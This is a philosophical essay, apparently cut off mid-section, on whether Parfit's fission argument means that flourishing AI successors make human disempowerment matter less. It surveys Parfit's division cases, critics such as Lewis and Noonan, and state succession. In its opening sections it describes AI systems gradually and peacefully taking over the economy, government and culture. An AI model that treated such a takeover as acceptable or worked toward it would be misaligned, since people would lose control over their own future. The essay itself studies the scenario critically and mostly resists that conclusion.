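# If civilization divides into human and AI lineages: does a flourishing successor make human disempowerment matter less?

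## The question, the scenario and the basic ideas

In the philosophy of personal identity, fission is an imagined case in which one person divides into two later people, each of whom continues that person's mental life. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that someone who faces fission loses almost nothing worth caring about, although neither later person is strictly identical with the original. A civilization might one day face something similar. Humanity could build artificial intelligence (AI) that carries on its languages, knowledge and unfinished work, while humans live on beside these systems with little say in what happens. Today's civilization would then have divided into two lineages, with the AI lineage doing much better than the human one.

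The question is whether the success of the AI lineage makes the human loss of influence matter less. People already take similar comfort in children, pupils and institutions that outlast them, and Parfit's argument seems to give reasons for it. But "matters less" can mean at least three different things, and much of the answer depends on which is meant.

### The scenario

Suppose that humans build AI systems that learn from the human record, hold recognizably human values and take up human projects such as proving theorems, writing novels and arguing about justice. The AI lineage flourishes, and over some decades it peacefully comes to run the economy, most of government and most of culture. Humans keep their homes, their medicine and their leisure, and may be richer than any generation before them. But elections, where people still hold them, decide very little, human spending has very little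 influence, and what humans want has almost no effect on where civilization goes.

The idea is older than present-day AI. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines could carry on human cultural evolution "without us, and without the genes that built us". A decade later, according to The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), he forecast a long and idyllic human retirement, perhaps from 2050, in which robots would supply wealth, health and pleasure while far surpassing people in body and mind. Moravec welcomed the prospect. A synopsis of one of his later books by the bookseller Blackwell's quotes him on machines that "share our goals and values" and are the "children of our minds".

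"Retirement" is a slightly misleading word for the humans' position in this scenario, because they have lost more than their jobs. A retired person can usually still vote, sue, or go back to work.

### What disempowerment is

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which humans are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". It separates absolute disempowerment, in which people may struggle to secure even what they need, from relative disempowerment, in which people live well but no longer have much influence, as in the scenario above. Disempowerment here means a lasting loss of human influence over the economy, culture and government, whether or not people also lose their lives or comfort.

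*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment strictly, as the loss of both humanity's influence over civilization's long-term course and any realistic means of regaining it. Delegation alone does not meet this definition. A public that hands its tax system to software has not lost power in this sense if it can still replace the software or change the rules.

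People can be comfortable but powerless because control exists at different levels. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and note that someone can keep control at one level while losing it at another. In the scenario, a person can plan her week and carry out the plan, but humanity as a whole cannot do this for the coming century. Chin and colleagues also summarize three mechanisms of disempowerment from earlier work by Bales. The scenario comes closest to disenfranchisement, in which AI systems play the key role in determining humanity's future. It need not involve domination, in which AI systems actively exercise power over people.

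None of this requires violence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed human participation to run. That need fades once machines do most of the work better or more cheaply. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. Companies that gain from replacing people can use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion, and whoever keeps relying on people loses ground to competitors who do not. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a likely earlier stage, in which humans working with AI assistants outcompete humans working alone, even where the teams' output fits human values less well.

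Whether events would go this way is disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes two of the gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, and traces such accounts to a shared assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI. The comparison with Parfit's cases of division does not depend on the forecast. Those cases were science fiction, and Parfit knew the objection to them. The philosopher W. V. Quine had warned against asking what sameness of person logically requires in unprecedented circumstances, as if words had a force beyond what past needs gave them. Parfit replied that people react strongly to these cases, and that their reactions reveal beliefs about themselves and not just about words. Imagining a divided civilization could be defended in the same way, though reactions to it may be weaker and less settled.

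### Parfit's terms

Philosophers use the phrase "what matters in survival" for whatever gives someone reason for special concern about a future person's life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* illustrates the issue with an operation on two patients, here called Ann and Ben. Surgeons will put Ann's brain into Ben's head, and the person who wakes up will be in terrible pain unless one of them pays a large sum beforehand. If both are entirely selfish, who has a reason to pay? The natural answer is whichever of them will be the person who wakes up. Parfit's answer is whichever of them stands in the right psychological relation to that person, and he thought the two answers could differ.

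This rests on reductionism, the view that a person's continued existence consists only in physical and psychological facts, with no further fact such as the persistence of a soul. Parfit's everyday example is a club that meets for several years and then stops. Some years later, a few of the members form a club with the same name and rules. Is it the old club, or a new one exactly like it? If no rule settles the matter and the members have no view, there is no answer, even though everyone knows all the facts about who met, when, and under what rules. Parfit calls such a question empty. Most people are reductionists about clubs and nations without having thought about it. They find it much harder to be reductionists about themselves, because "Am I about to die?" seems to need a yes or a no. It is easy to be a reductionist about a civilization, and whether AI successors would count as part of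 humanity may be an empty question too.

Psychological connectedness consists of direct links between mental states at different times. If someone decides on Monday to phone her brother and does so on Tuesday, the intention and the act form one such link. A memory of Monday's lunch is another, and so is a belief or desire that she continues to have. Connectedness comes in degrees, since a person today and a person yesterday might be connected by several thousand links or only one. Parfit suggests that connectedness is strong when the number of links over a day is at least half the number that nearly every actual person has over a day.

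Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. The Stanford entry illustrates a chain using memory alone. A student pays a fine for overdue library books. As a middle-aged lawyer, she remembers paying it. As an old woman, she remembers her legal career but nothing of her youth. No memory connects the old woman directly to the student, but a chain connects them through the lawyer. Parfit needs the chains because identity is transitive, which means that if X is Y and Y is Z, then X is Z. Continuity is also transitive, but strong connectedness is not, because it weakens over the years.

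He nonetheless thought connectedness was the more important of the two relations. That is awkward for anything as long-lived as a civilization, because a thousand years from now either lineage, including the human one, might be continuous with present-day humanity but hardly connected to it.

Relation R is Parfit's name for psychological connectedness and/or continuity with the right kind of cause. For example, a woman wakes from a night's sleep with the same beliefs and temperament, and the plan she made before she dozed off, because her brain preserved them through the night. Parfit's example of a mountaineer illustrates why the cause might matter. The mountaineer falls and is unconscious for a while. Afterwards his companion tells him what the companion shouted just before the fall. Years later the mountaineer may seem to remember hearing the shout. He did hear it, but the apparent memory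 comes from the later conversation, so it is not a real memory of the experience.

Parfit held that any cause will do. He compared an unusual cause to an artificial eye that reliably gives a blind person the visual experiences a natural eye would have given. People could dispute whether this is really seeing, but it would be just as good. Any claim that AI successors continue humanity needs a similarly permissive view, because whatever they inherit reaches them through texts, recordings and engineering rather than through a surviving brain.

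Identity differs from relation R only in that it also requires uniqueness, the condition that relation R holds to only one future person. Parfit thought that relation R was what fundamentally mattered, so he could hold that dividing is about as good as surviving.

### The three cases

Three cases isolate the effect of a flourishing successor.

| Case | The human lineage | The AI lineage |
|---|---|---|
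| A | Humans keep their power | There are no successors |
| B | Humans lose their power | No successor flourishes |
| C | Humans lose their power | Successors flourish |

Case A is the baseline, showing what humans had to lose. The question is whether the human loss is smaller in C than in B. For a fair comparison, human lives in B and C must be alike, with the same comforts and lack of say for the same length of time. If flourishing successors were also kinder to the humans around them, C would be better for humans, but for a reason unrelated to division.

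Case B is possible because machines could run society without any of them having a life that goes well. Kulveit and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's image of a Disneyland with no children, a society full of technical marvels with nobody there to enjoy them. In case B some humans are still around, but they no longer run society.

In a fourth case, humans keep their power and successors flourish beside them. Anyone who could have that would have little reason to settle for C. If the human loss in C turned out to be small, that would affect how we should regard C if it came about, but it would not mean that anyone should bring it about.

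### Three meanings of "matters less"

On the prudential reading, the claim is about how much reason people alive before the division have for special concern about the human lineage. If the AI lineage carries forward most of what they care about in their civilization, then perhaps they have less reason in C than in B to dread what happens to the human lineage. This reading is the closest to Parfit, whose argument is about the concern of someone who is going to divide. But it leaves out everyone born after the division. A woman born into the human lineage a century later has one life, in the lineage that lost, and whatever consolation her ancestors found in the other lineage does not pass to her. Even for her ancestors, the conclusion does not automatically follow, because someone who gains a second thing to care about may care just as much as before about the first.

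On the outcome reading, the outcome as a whole is less bad in C than in B, judged from no one's point of view in particular. This is almost trivially true if the successors' lives count at all and nothing else differs, because C contains everything in B plus a great many good lives. But a better total doesn't mean that the human loss is smaller. Suppose a couple's son loses his job in the same month that their daughter wins a promotion. The family has had a better month than it would have had without the promotion, but the son is still out of work. Here, an offset means a reduction in the badness of one lineage's loss because the other lineage does well, and a better total is not enough to show that there is one. The better total also doesn't depend on any connection with humanity, since flourishing aliens with no human ancestry would raise it just as much.

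On the moral-weight reading, which goes furthest, human interests themselves count for less in C than in B. Anyone deciding what to do should give less weight in C to a person's interest in self-government, for example, or in avoiding pain. It is hard to see how Parfit's argument alone could support this. If a surgeon's two patients came from the division of a single person, the surgeon would still owe each of them a full anaesthetic. Parfit did draw moral conclusions from his view of persons. Steuwer (2020) explains in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* that Parfit took this view to undermine the importance of the separateness of persons, roughly the idea that a benefit to one person does not make up for a burden on another. Steuwer rejects the step from what matters in prudential concern to moral theory. Even if that step is sound, it concerns how to weigh gains against losses across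 different lives, and does not justify giving any group's interests less weight.

These readings are easy to confuse. Even if a future with flourishing successors is good overall, it doesn't follow that the humans in it have little to complain about. The first claim belongs to the outcome reading and the second to the moral-weight reading, so getting from one to the other takes a further argument.

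### What the comparison takes for granted

Case C rests on two assumptions, either of which could be false. The first is that humanity and its AI successors are strongly connected: the successors hold a large share of human knowledge, values and purposes, and do so because humans did. A weaker connection would remove most of the support for the prudential reading, since the AI lineage would then be more like a foreign civilization that happened to start nearby. It would not affect the simple claim that C is a better outcome than B.

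The other assumption is that the successors' lives can go well or badly for them. Nobody knows whether this would be true. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) treats it as a significant "if" that can't be ruled out, given current uncertainty about machine consciousness. It argues that humans who created rational machines would owe them the chance to flourish, as well as having to align them with human goals. It also distinguishes the flourishing of individuals from the flourishing of a species. This matters here because an AI lineage could grow and spread while its members led wretched lives, or lives in which nothing was good or bad for them. Flourishing in case C therefore has to mean that the members' lives go well. If successors cannot have such lives, C is no different from B, however much of human culture the machines preserve.

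## Parfit's argument that dividing is about as good as surviving

The prudential reading depends on Parfit's argument about a single person more than the other two readings do, and it can be no stronger than that argument. Parfit combines operations whose outcomes seem easy to describe into one whose outcome is hard to describe.

### My Division

In the first operation, a man's body and his identical twin's brain are fatally injured, so surgeons put the man's healthy brain into his twin's healthy body. Parfit thinks the person who wakes up is clearly the man whose brain was moved, because getting a whole new body is only the limiting case of getting a new heart or new lungs. People have also survived after a stroke or injury disabled one hemisphere of the brain, though some had to relearn adult speech or the control of both hands. Parfit supposes that each of the man's hemispheres has the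 full range of abilities, so that he could lose either without having to relearn anything. He would then also survive if surgeons moved half of his brain into his twin's body and destroyed the other half.

In My Division, the patient is one of three identical triplets. His body is fatally injured, and so are his brothers' brains. Surgeons transplant both halves of his brain, one into each brother's body. Two people wake up, and each believes he is the patient, seems to remember the patient's life and has the patient's character. Philosophers often call them Lefty and Righty, after the half of the brain each received.

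Parfit, who took the case from the philosopher David Wiggins, doubted that anyone would ever divide the lower brain without damaging it, but he considered this obstacle merely technical. Surgeons had already disconnected the hemispheres of actual patients, and Parfit took the result to be two streams of consciousness in one head, each continuous with the original. The obstacle would have been more serious if a stream of consciousness could not divide, because that might have supported the view that each person is an indivisible soul.

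There are four possible accounts of what happens to the patient: he does not survive, he survives as Lefty, he survives as Righty, or he survives as both.

The patient would have survived if only one half of his brain had, so it is hard to claim that he does not survive when both halves do. "How could a double success be a failure?" Parfit asks. If the patient survives as only one of the two people, something must make him that one, and nothing could, because the halves of the brain are exactly alike and so, at first, are the people. Performing the operation would not settle the matter either. Lefty would be convinced that he was the patient, but he would know that Righty had the same conviction on the same evidence.

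Parfit considers several ways to say that the patient survives as both, and concludes that they all distort the concept of a person too much. One account is that Lefty and Righty are one person with two bodies and a divided mind. Parfit does not dismiss this outright, since he thinks a single person can have a divided mind for a while. But suppose that Lefty and Righty live at opposite ends of the Earth, have poor memories and change in appearance, and meet years later on a tennis court without recognizing each other. One man would then be playing tennis against himself, while believing in each half of his mind that he faced a stranger. Another account is that Lefty and Righty are two people who together make up the patient, as the Pope's three crowns form one crown. If they fought a duel, we would then have to ask whether three people were fighting.

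A believer in souls could insist that one of the four answers is true and that nobody will ever know which. Parfit thinks the evidence is against souls, and without them he sees only one outcome with four descriptions. He compares the case to the split of the French Socialist Party in 1881. Whether the old party ended or carried on as one of the two new ones is an empty question, like the one about the re-formed club. Parfit does think the best description of the patient's case is that neither Lefty nor Righty is the patient, because one person cannot be identical with two and picking one of them would be arbitrary. Strictly speaking, the patient dies, but Parfit claims that this way of dying is about as good as ordinary survival.

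### The argument in steps

1. If surgeons transplant the left half of the patient's brain and destroy the right half, the patient survives, and his relation to the person who wakes up contains what matters in survival.
2. In My Division, the patient's relation to Lefty is in itself the same as that relation. The only difference is that Righty exists too.
3. Whether a relation contains what matters depends, at least for the most part, on what the relation is in itself and not on what happens to anyone else.
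4. So the patient's relation to Lefty contains all or nearly all of what matters, and the same goes for his relation to Righty. Dividing is about as good as surviving.
5. The patient is identical with neither Lefty nor Righty.
6. So identity is not what matters in survival.

The claim about division in step 4 does not depend on the claim in step 5 that the patient is neither of the resulting people. Several critics argue against what Parfit says about identity but not against what he says about division.

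A natural objection is that the patient is missing after My Division. Parfit answers with an analogy in *The Unimportance of Identity*. He imagines a community in which every couple has exactly two children, always twins, and a child who loses its twin suffers psychological damage. People there believe it matters greatly that every child has a twin. Then some couples start to have triplets. They clearly shouldn't be dismayed that none of their children has a twin, because the children lack twins only in the sense that each has two siblings instead of one. What mattered was having at least one sibling. In the same way, Parfit says, what matters is that at least one living person will continue the patient's mental life.

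### What uniqueness adds

Parfit puts the relation between identity and relation R in a formula:

PI = R + U

PI stands for personal identity and U for uniqueness. Assuming that personal identity has value, there are four views about what U contributes:

- R has no value without U.
- U adds to the value of R, but R has value without it.
- U makes no difference to the value of R.
- U reduces the value of R, though not to nothing.

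Someone who regards division as death must hold that R is worthless without U. Parfit rejects this and thinks any difference U makes, in either direction, is small. His reason is step 3, the intrinsicness premise. Righty's existence does not change the patient's relation to Lefty in itself, so it cannot remove most of that relation's value.

The premise is easiest to believe when the two transplants happen in different wings of a hospital. Surgeons in one wing put the left half of the patient's brain into a brother's body, while someone in the other wing drops and destroys the right half. If the patient is identical with a future person only when there is no rival, he is the person who wakes up only because of the accident. Had both transplants succeeded, he would have been neither of the two people who woke up. Anyone who cared about identity for its own sake would therefore have to hope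 that the second transplant failed.

The philosopher Bernard Williams had drawn a different lesson from such stories. He held that whether someone now and someone later are the same person cannot depend on facts about third parties, and that something so important cannot depend on a trivial fact. Parfit finds both requirements plausible but argues that no plausible criterion of identity meets them. For instance, a criterion might require a survivor to have more than half of the original brain. Only one survivor could then qualify, but life or death would depend on a few cells. Parfit therefore applies the requirements to what matters instead of to identity. Relation R to Lefty holds whatever happens in the other wing, and a trivial difference cannot keep it from holding.

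This argument is persuasive for memory and character, but it would not be for every valuable relation. A sole heir is better off than one of two heirs, even though each heir's relation to the dead parent may be the same. Lefty does not have fewer of the patient's memories because Righty has them too, but they cannot both have the whole of the patient's house. Influence over a civilization's future seems more like the house, in that the two lineages would have to share it.

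Parfit allows that division may be somewhat worse than ordinary survival. It might be uncanny to live in a world with someone exactly like oneself. If the patient most wanted to write a certain book, Lefty and Righty would both want to write it, and it would be pointless for both to do so. The woman he loves might love them both, but she could not give each of them her undivided attention. Parfit also allows that division may be somewhat better, since it brings twice as many years of life and lets the two people pursue different ambitions. But he thinks it is indefensible to treat division as death. That would be like hearing of a drug that could double the rest of one's life and regarding taking it as dying. The only difference is that in division the extra years are lived at the same time.

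In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* (1976), Parfit considered the complaint that multiplication "brings too much" and threatens a person's integrity. He thought this defensible only as a claim that division is not quite as good as survival. He wrote that perhaps being married twice can't be quite as good as being married once, but it would be absurd to say that it amounts to remaining single.

### Does the patient survive after all?

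Parfit's argument that identity is not what matters requires that the patient be neither of the resulting people, or at least that he not be identical with everyone he has reason to care about. Gustafsson (2017), in *The Unimportance of Being Any Future Person*, distinguishes two readings of "identity is what matters". On the strong reading, a person has reason for prudential concern about a particular future person only if they are identical. My Division refutes this, since the patient has reason for such concern about both Lefty and Righty but cannot be both. On the weak reading, a person has reason for prudential concern about somebody at a future time only if he is identical with somebody alive at that time. As Jens Johansson had noticed, My Division does not refute this, because the patient might be identical with exactly one of the two, with no fact about which.

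Gustafsson repairs the argument by letting Righty die first. Years later the only person left alive is Lefty, now an old man. Before the operation, the patient had reason for concern about this old man, because he would have had such reason if the right half of his brain had never reached another body. On the weak reading, the patient must then be identical with someone alive at that time, and Lefty is the only candidate. So the patient was Lefty all along and was never Righty. That is hard to accept, because the patient stood in the same relation to both, and Lefty could have outlived Righty by only a few moments after several decades, so the weak reading fails too.

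David Lewis tried to preserve the importance of both continuity and identity. In his view, My Division involves two people from the start, who share a body and every experience until the operation. Gilmore, in *Homunculi are people too!*, compares them to two roads that share a first stretch and then fork. For Lewis, a person is made up of stages in time, and Lefty and Righty have the same early stages but different later ones. Nobody goes out of existence in the operation, so we don't have to choose between continuity and identity.

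Parfit replied that psychological continuity can still hold without identity. Before the operation, Righty's present stage is psychologically continuous with Lefty's later life. If continuity is what matters, then Lefty's later life gives Righty what matters in survival, even though that life belongs to Lefty, not Righty. Parfit also thought it strange to count two people before the division, and compared it to claiming that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945.

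In *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, Lewis (1983) answered with a case in which one of the two dies soon after the division and the other lives on for many years. Before they separate, the two share every thought. A single thought cannot be both a selfish wish for one man's survival and a selfish wish for the other's, so the most ordinary wish they can have is the plural "let us survive." This wish can be weak, that at least one of us survive, or strong, that all of us survive. Lewis argues that the weak wish is the one that counts, because if the strong one did, even the man who lives on for decades would lack what he wanted, and he plainly has what matters.

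Lewis illustrates the weak wish with a kind of insurance from a novel by Justin Leiber. A machine periodically records a customer's mind and, after a fatal accident, plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. Anyone who would be fairly content with this policy mainly has the weak wish. Lewis concedes that a man who really desired that he himself survive would not get what he wanted if he were the one who died early. He denies only that someone who shares all his thoughts with another person could have exactly that desire.

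Lewis is close to Parfit on the practical question, because he also thinks that division gives people what they want. The civilizational counterpart of his weak wish is that at least one of our lineages flourish. That wish comes true in case C but not in case B, so people who held it before the division would have less to dread in C. But the argument for the weak wish depends on the two parties having the same thoughts. Once they separate, each can want something for himself alone, and the one who does badly can be disappointed.

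Olson (2019), in *Parfit's Metaphysics and What Matters in Survival*, argues that Parfit's conclusions depend on an unstated theory of material things, which Olson calls a capacious ontology, and do not follow from reductionism. Noonan (2024), in *The Fission Argument for the Unimportance of Identity Cannot Be Correct*, explains this as the theory that every matter-filled region of space and time contains a material thing with exactly the same boundaries. One such region covers the patient from birth to the operation and then Lefty until his death. If a material thing fills that region, someone who existed before the operation still exists afterwards.

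The capacious ontology undermines Parfit's use of My Division. He needs a case of continuity without survival, but according to this ontology division always involves survival. Only a weaker claim remains, that what matters to someone about to divide is that a person who now coincides with him will live on. Noonan quotes Olson's prediction that this weaker claim would baffle most people.

Noonan argues that the case against identity fails even without a capacious ontology. He says a person cannot go out of existence unless something happens to him, and a mere change in his relations to others does not count. A man becomes a widower when his long-separated wife dies, but nothing thereby happens to him. If only the left half of a patient's brain is transplanted, the patient survives. Transplanting the right half elsewhere does nothing further to the man who wakes up with the left half, so if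 he existed before the operation in the first case, he also did in the second. Noonan thinks people differ in this way from holes, which can be eliminated by lowering the ground around them.

Parfit could accept the comparison with holes, at least for the word "same". In his view, the second transplant changes only whether the relation can be called identity, just as a third child stops two siblings from being called twins. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much of a further fact one took survival to be, and the disagreement may not go away. This disagreement matters less for a divided civilization than it seems to. Noonan accepts, for the sake of argument, that My Division contains everything that matters in the single transplant. He even thinks Parfit has a good defence of this, because a patient offered the choice would have no reason to prefer the single transplant. If Olson and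 Noonan are right, dividing may still be about as good as surviving, but it is good because somebody survives.

### Johnston's defence of ordinary concern

Parfit's second argument against the importance of identity does not use division. If personal identity just consists in certain other facts, he reasons, then only those other facts can matter. The philosopher Mark Johnston called this an Argument from Below. He replied with an Argument from Above, on which facts about brains and memories might matter only because together they make up a person's continued life, which is important in itself.

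Parfit tests the two arguments on a patient who will never regain consciousness but whose heart still beats. By Johnston's reasoning, one could argue that being alive is good, that being alive here consists in having a heartbeat, and that the heartbeat is therefore good. Parfit thinks this treats language as more important than reality. If the heartbeat does no one any good in itself, it cannot become important just because the word "alive" applies to the patient.

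Johnston also objected that the Argument from Below proves too much. If everything consists in facts about fundamental particles, and no such fact matters in itself, it would follow that nothing matters. Parfit replies that his principle requires a closer connection between the facts, and covers only cases in which the higher-level fact is a matter of description. Someone who understood the concept of a person could work out whether a person still existed from all the facts about that person's physical and psychological continuity, but could not work out everything relevant about the person from how the particles in their body moved.

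That answers the charge of nihilism, but it does not show that concern for one's own future must be justified by the more basic facts that survival consists in. The philosopher Ernest Sosa imagines someone who values cubes but is indifferent to whether things have six square faces. If this person learns that cubes just are solids with six square faces, they should start to value the faces rather than stop valuing cubes. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, replies with the example of someone who treasures amethyst because they believe it magically prevents drunkenness, and then learns that it is ordinary violet quartz. It would be reasonable for this person to value amethyst less.

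Which example is the better guide depends on whether people care about their own futures because they believe in something like a soul. Parfit thinks such a belief may well underlie part of their concern. Johnston holds that the concern is justified on its face, without any metaphysical theory. Bělohrad disputes this view in *Can We Do Without a Metaphysical Theory of Personal Identity in Practice?* (2014). Johnston has a point, since a child who dreads tomorrow's injection has no theory of personal identity. But the child would stop dreading the injection on learning that someone else would get it, so the dread depends on some belief about who will feel the pain.

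Johnston presents division as a paradox, according to Garrett's *Johnston on Fission* (2004), but he does not regard it as a catastrophe. Weir reports that Johnston thinks it reasonable for someone about to divide to extend self-concern to both of the resulting people. This is a sensible response to a bizarre case, but it does not show that identity never matters. Johnston and Parfit would therefore give the patient much the same advice but differ about the next case. If Parfit is right, concern should follow relation R wherever it holds, whereas if Johnston is right, each extension of concern needs its own defence. Anyone who takes comfort in AI successors would then have to explain why it is reasonable to extend concern to them.

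### The price of reductionism

Weir finds a problem for people who accept Parfit's view and want to benefit from it. Transhumanists hope to escape ageing and death through technology, some by transferring their minds to computers. They want to go on living in far better conditions, which assumes that one's own future existence matters a great deal. When asked why the person in the computer would be them, they tend to give a reductionist answer: a person is a pattern of memories, values and dispositions, and the computer would preserve that pattern. But if Parfit is right, reductionism makes one's own future existence much less important, which removes the reason for wanting the transfer.

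Parfit had allowed for this result. He held that, if reductionism is true, relation R may matter nearly as much as identity does, but both may matter much less than identity would if it were a deep further fact. He later wrote that he would not look forward to the life of a replica who was going to take up his life where he left off. He suspected that even ordinary survival gives no ground for this kind of anticipation.

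Dividing can be about as good as surviving even if surviving is not worth very much, just as a replacement ticket is as good as the original even if the concert has been cancelled. Reductionism could therefore make a successor less comforting while leaving it as good as survival. If what the AI lineage carries forward matters less than people thought, they have less to dread in case B, where nothing flourishing carries it forward, and less to console them in case C.

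Weir considers whether we might still place some modest value on the continuities themselves. He thinks few people would find this attractive, and says he would rather live on by having children and writing philosophy articles. Those who did find it attractive would have reason to prefer changes that keep the continuities strong, and so to be conservative about human nature. The same holds for anyone who values AI successors as a continuation of humanity. The more they value this connection, the more they should want the successors to resemble us, and the less they should welcome successors who soon become stranger and more impressive.

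The dilemma is probably less severe for civilizations than for persons. Reductionism lowers the value of survival by removing belief in a further fact, and few people hold such a belief about their civilization. A Dane who learns that Denmark consists in people living together in certain ways on a certain territory does not usually care less about it.

### The scope of the conclusion

If Parfit's argument works, a person who is going to divide has about as much reason to be content with her own division as with ordinary survival, provided that each of the two resulting people will be fully continuous with her and will have a good life.

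Dividing is about as good as surviving only if the continuity is strong. Parfit argued that a person may rationally care less about his distant future if fewer of his present hopes, loves and ideals will survive into it. By the same reasoning, the fewer of these a successor inherited, the poorer a substitute for survival it would be. In My Division, the patient's life in his old body also ends with the operation, so the case does not settle what to say about another of Parfit's cases, in which the original lives on for a few days beside a replica.

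Parfit's argument is about the concern of the person who is going to divide. When Lefty and Righty wake up, each has one life, and the argument gives Righty no reason to mind his own troubles less because Lefty is well.

Both lives have to be good because "what matters in survival" has two senses, which Parfit separates in a footnote. One is the prudential sense used so far, and the other, the desirability sense, covers whatever makes survival good. He notes that the two coincide in his examples, as they do when two healthy people wake up. They differ if Righty is going to wake up in agony. The patient then has the same reason to dread Righty's pain as he would have to dread his own after the single transplant, and Lefty's good health does not take that reason away. The intrinsicness premise also counts against the idea that it could, because if what matters in the patient's relation to Lefty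 does not depend on whether Righty exists, then what matters in his relation to Righty does not depend on how well Lefty fares.

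## Whether a civilization can divide as a person does

Parfit compares persons to nations as well as clubs, and quotes David Hume, who likened the soul to a republic or commonwealth. In *Personal Identity and Rationality*, Parfit (1982) says that a nation's survival consists of demographic, territorial, cultural and political continuities. Each of these can weaken by degrees.

The Norman Conquest weakened several of them at once. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit says it may be unclear whether the same nation survived. The question is empty, like the one about the re-formed club. People sometimes divide English history into a series of nations, such as Anglo-Saxon, Medieval and Post-Imperial England.

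The Norman Conquest was also a case of disempowerment. English villagers kept their language, their neighbours and the fields they worked, while a small foreign elite took over nearly all the great estates and high offices. To judge how badly the English fared, one would look at rents, courts and taxes, and knowing whether England was still the same nation would not help.

### From nations to persons and back

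Parfit reasons from groups to persons. Applying My Division to a civilization reverses this direction, and only part of the argument carries over easily. Reductionism does, because people already accepted it about groups. The claim that division preserves what matters is harder to transfer, because it relied on three features of the patient's situation. The patient would have survived if surgeons had transplanted either half of his brain alone. His relation to Lefty was intrinsically the same whether or not Righty existed. He was also a single person with a stake in both resulting lives.

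All three are doubtful for a civilization. Almost everyone agrees that what matters survives in the single transplant, but people disagree about whether what matters about our civilization would survive if humans died out peacefully and AI successors carried on alone. Often this is because they disagree about who "we" are. The two lineages also cannot both have full influence over the future, just as the patient's two successors cannot both have the whole house. And it is hard to say who is in the patient's position.

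Political parties also differ from Parfit's patient in that a party that splits divides its members and property among its successors. When the French Socialist Party split in 1881, a member could follow one of the new parties but was unlikely to join both, and a printing press could go to only one. In My Division, by contrast, Lefty and Righty each receive all of the patient's character and memories.

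A division into human and AI lineages would fit neither pattern completely. Both lineages could have all of mathematics and Tolstoy. The people would not divide, since every living human would stay in the human lineage. Power would mostly move from the human lineage to the AI lineage. The comparison with My Division is therefore closest for knowledge and culture, and weakest for the influence that humans would lose.

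### How states and species divide

Czechoslovakia, a founding member of the United Nations, gave notice in December 1992 that it would cease to exist at the end of the month. The United Nations' *Czechoslovakia and Successor States* records that the Czech and Slovak republics applied for membership as successor states and joined on 19 January 1993. Neither inherited Czechoslovakia's status as a founding member, according to the American Bar Association's *How did the Soviet Union’s permanent seat end up in the hands*.

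The Soviet Union had ended differently a year earlier. According to the United Nations' *Russian Federation*, Boris Yeltsin wrote to the Secretary-General on 24 December 1991 that Russia was continuing the Soviet Union's membership in the Security Council and every other UN body, with the support of the 11 members of the Commonwealth of Independent States. Russia kept the permanent seat and the veto without applying for membership.

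The difference depended on what the new governments claimed and what other governments accepted, not on size. The Czech Republic had about two-thirds of Czechoslovakia's people, while Russia had about half of the Soviet Union's. Some still contest Russia's claim. In 2022, Ukraine's ambassador, Sergiy Kyslytsya, told the General Assembly that Russia's membership was not legitimate because the Assembly had never voted to admit it (IPS News, 2022). The UN Charter still names the Soviet Union. Kyslytsya's complaint is about the procedure Russia should have followed, so no further fact about territory or population in 1991 would resolve it.

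The new states took over much else without anyone having to decide whether either was the old state. CERN's *The Czech and Slovak Federal Republic ceases to exist* quotes a letter in which Czechoslovak diplomats assured the physics laboratory that both republics would take over the federation's obligations. The Czech legislature, in a proclamation circulated by the United Nations (1993), invoked a thousand-year tradition of Czech statehood and also called the new republic a successor state. A people can evidently see its history as unbroken while accepting that its latest state has ended.

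The permanent seat was different because only one state could have it. Being the continuing state was valuable to Russia because it entitled Russia to the seat. Similarly, if courts and governments in a divided civilization came to recognize AI institutions as the continuation of today's states, those institutions could acquire public land, treasuries and seats at treaty negotiations. That recognition would add to what humans had lost, so it would be odd to offer it to them as a consolation.

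When a species divides, no negotiation decides whether the original survives. Suppose a river cuts a population of lizards into two equal halves, which change until they can no longer interbreed. Most people would probably say that two new species have replaced the old one. But if a storm carries a dozen lizards to an island, where their descendants become a new species while millions on the mainland stay as they were, the old species seems to have carried on and produced a new one. The entomologist Willi Hennig, whose work underlies modern classification by ancestry, treated the parent species as ending in both cases, though the choice of convention makes no difference to how the mainland lizards live.

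From the human side, the arrival of AI successors looks more like budding than splitting, because humans stay biologically the same while a new lineage appears beside them. But when a new lineage of lizards buds off on an island, its members are few and remote, whereas the AI lineage ends up running the world humans live in.

### Which lineage continues more of the original?

Only the human lineage has demographic continuity, because its members are the children and grandchildren of people alive today. Humans also keep their homes and most of their territory. Both lineages inherit the culture, but if AI systems write most of the novels and prove most of the theorems, they may carry forward more of what people were trying to do.

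Political continuity is harder to assign to either lineage, because humans might keep the forms of government while AI systems do the work of governing. A parliament might still meet in the same building under the same constitution, while AI systems draft its laws, work out their costs and administer them.

The philosopher Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory is one way to choose between candidates like these. Under this theory, a later thing is the same as an earlier one if it continues the earlier thing more closely than anything else does, and closely enough. One of his examples is the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists that broke up in the 1930s. He imagines a few members reaching Istanbul and continuing to meet there, believing that the others are dead. They seem to be the Vienna Circle until they learn that a larger group has been meeting in America all along.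 The American group continues the Circle more closely, so the Istanbul group is only an offshoot.

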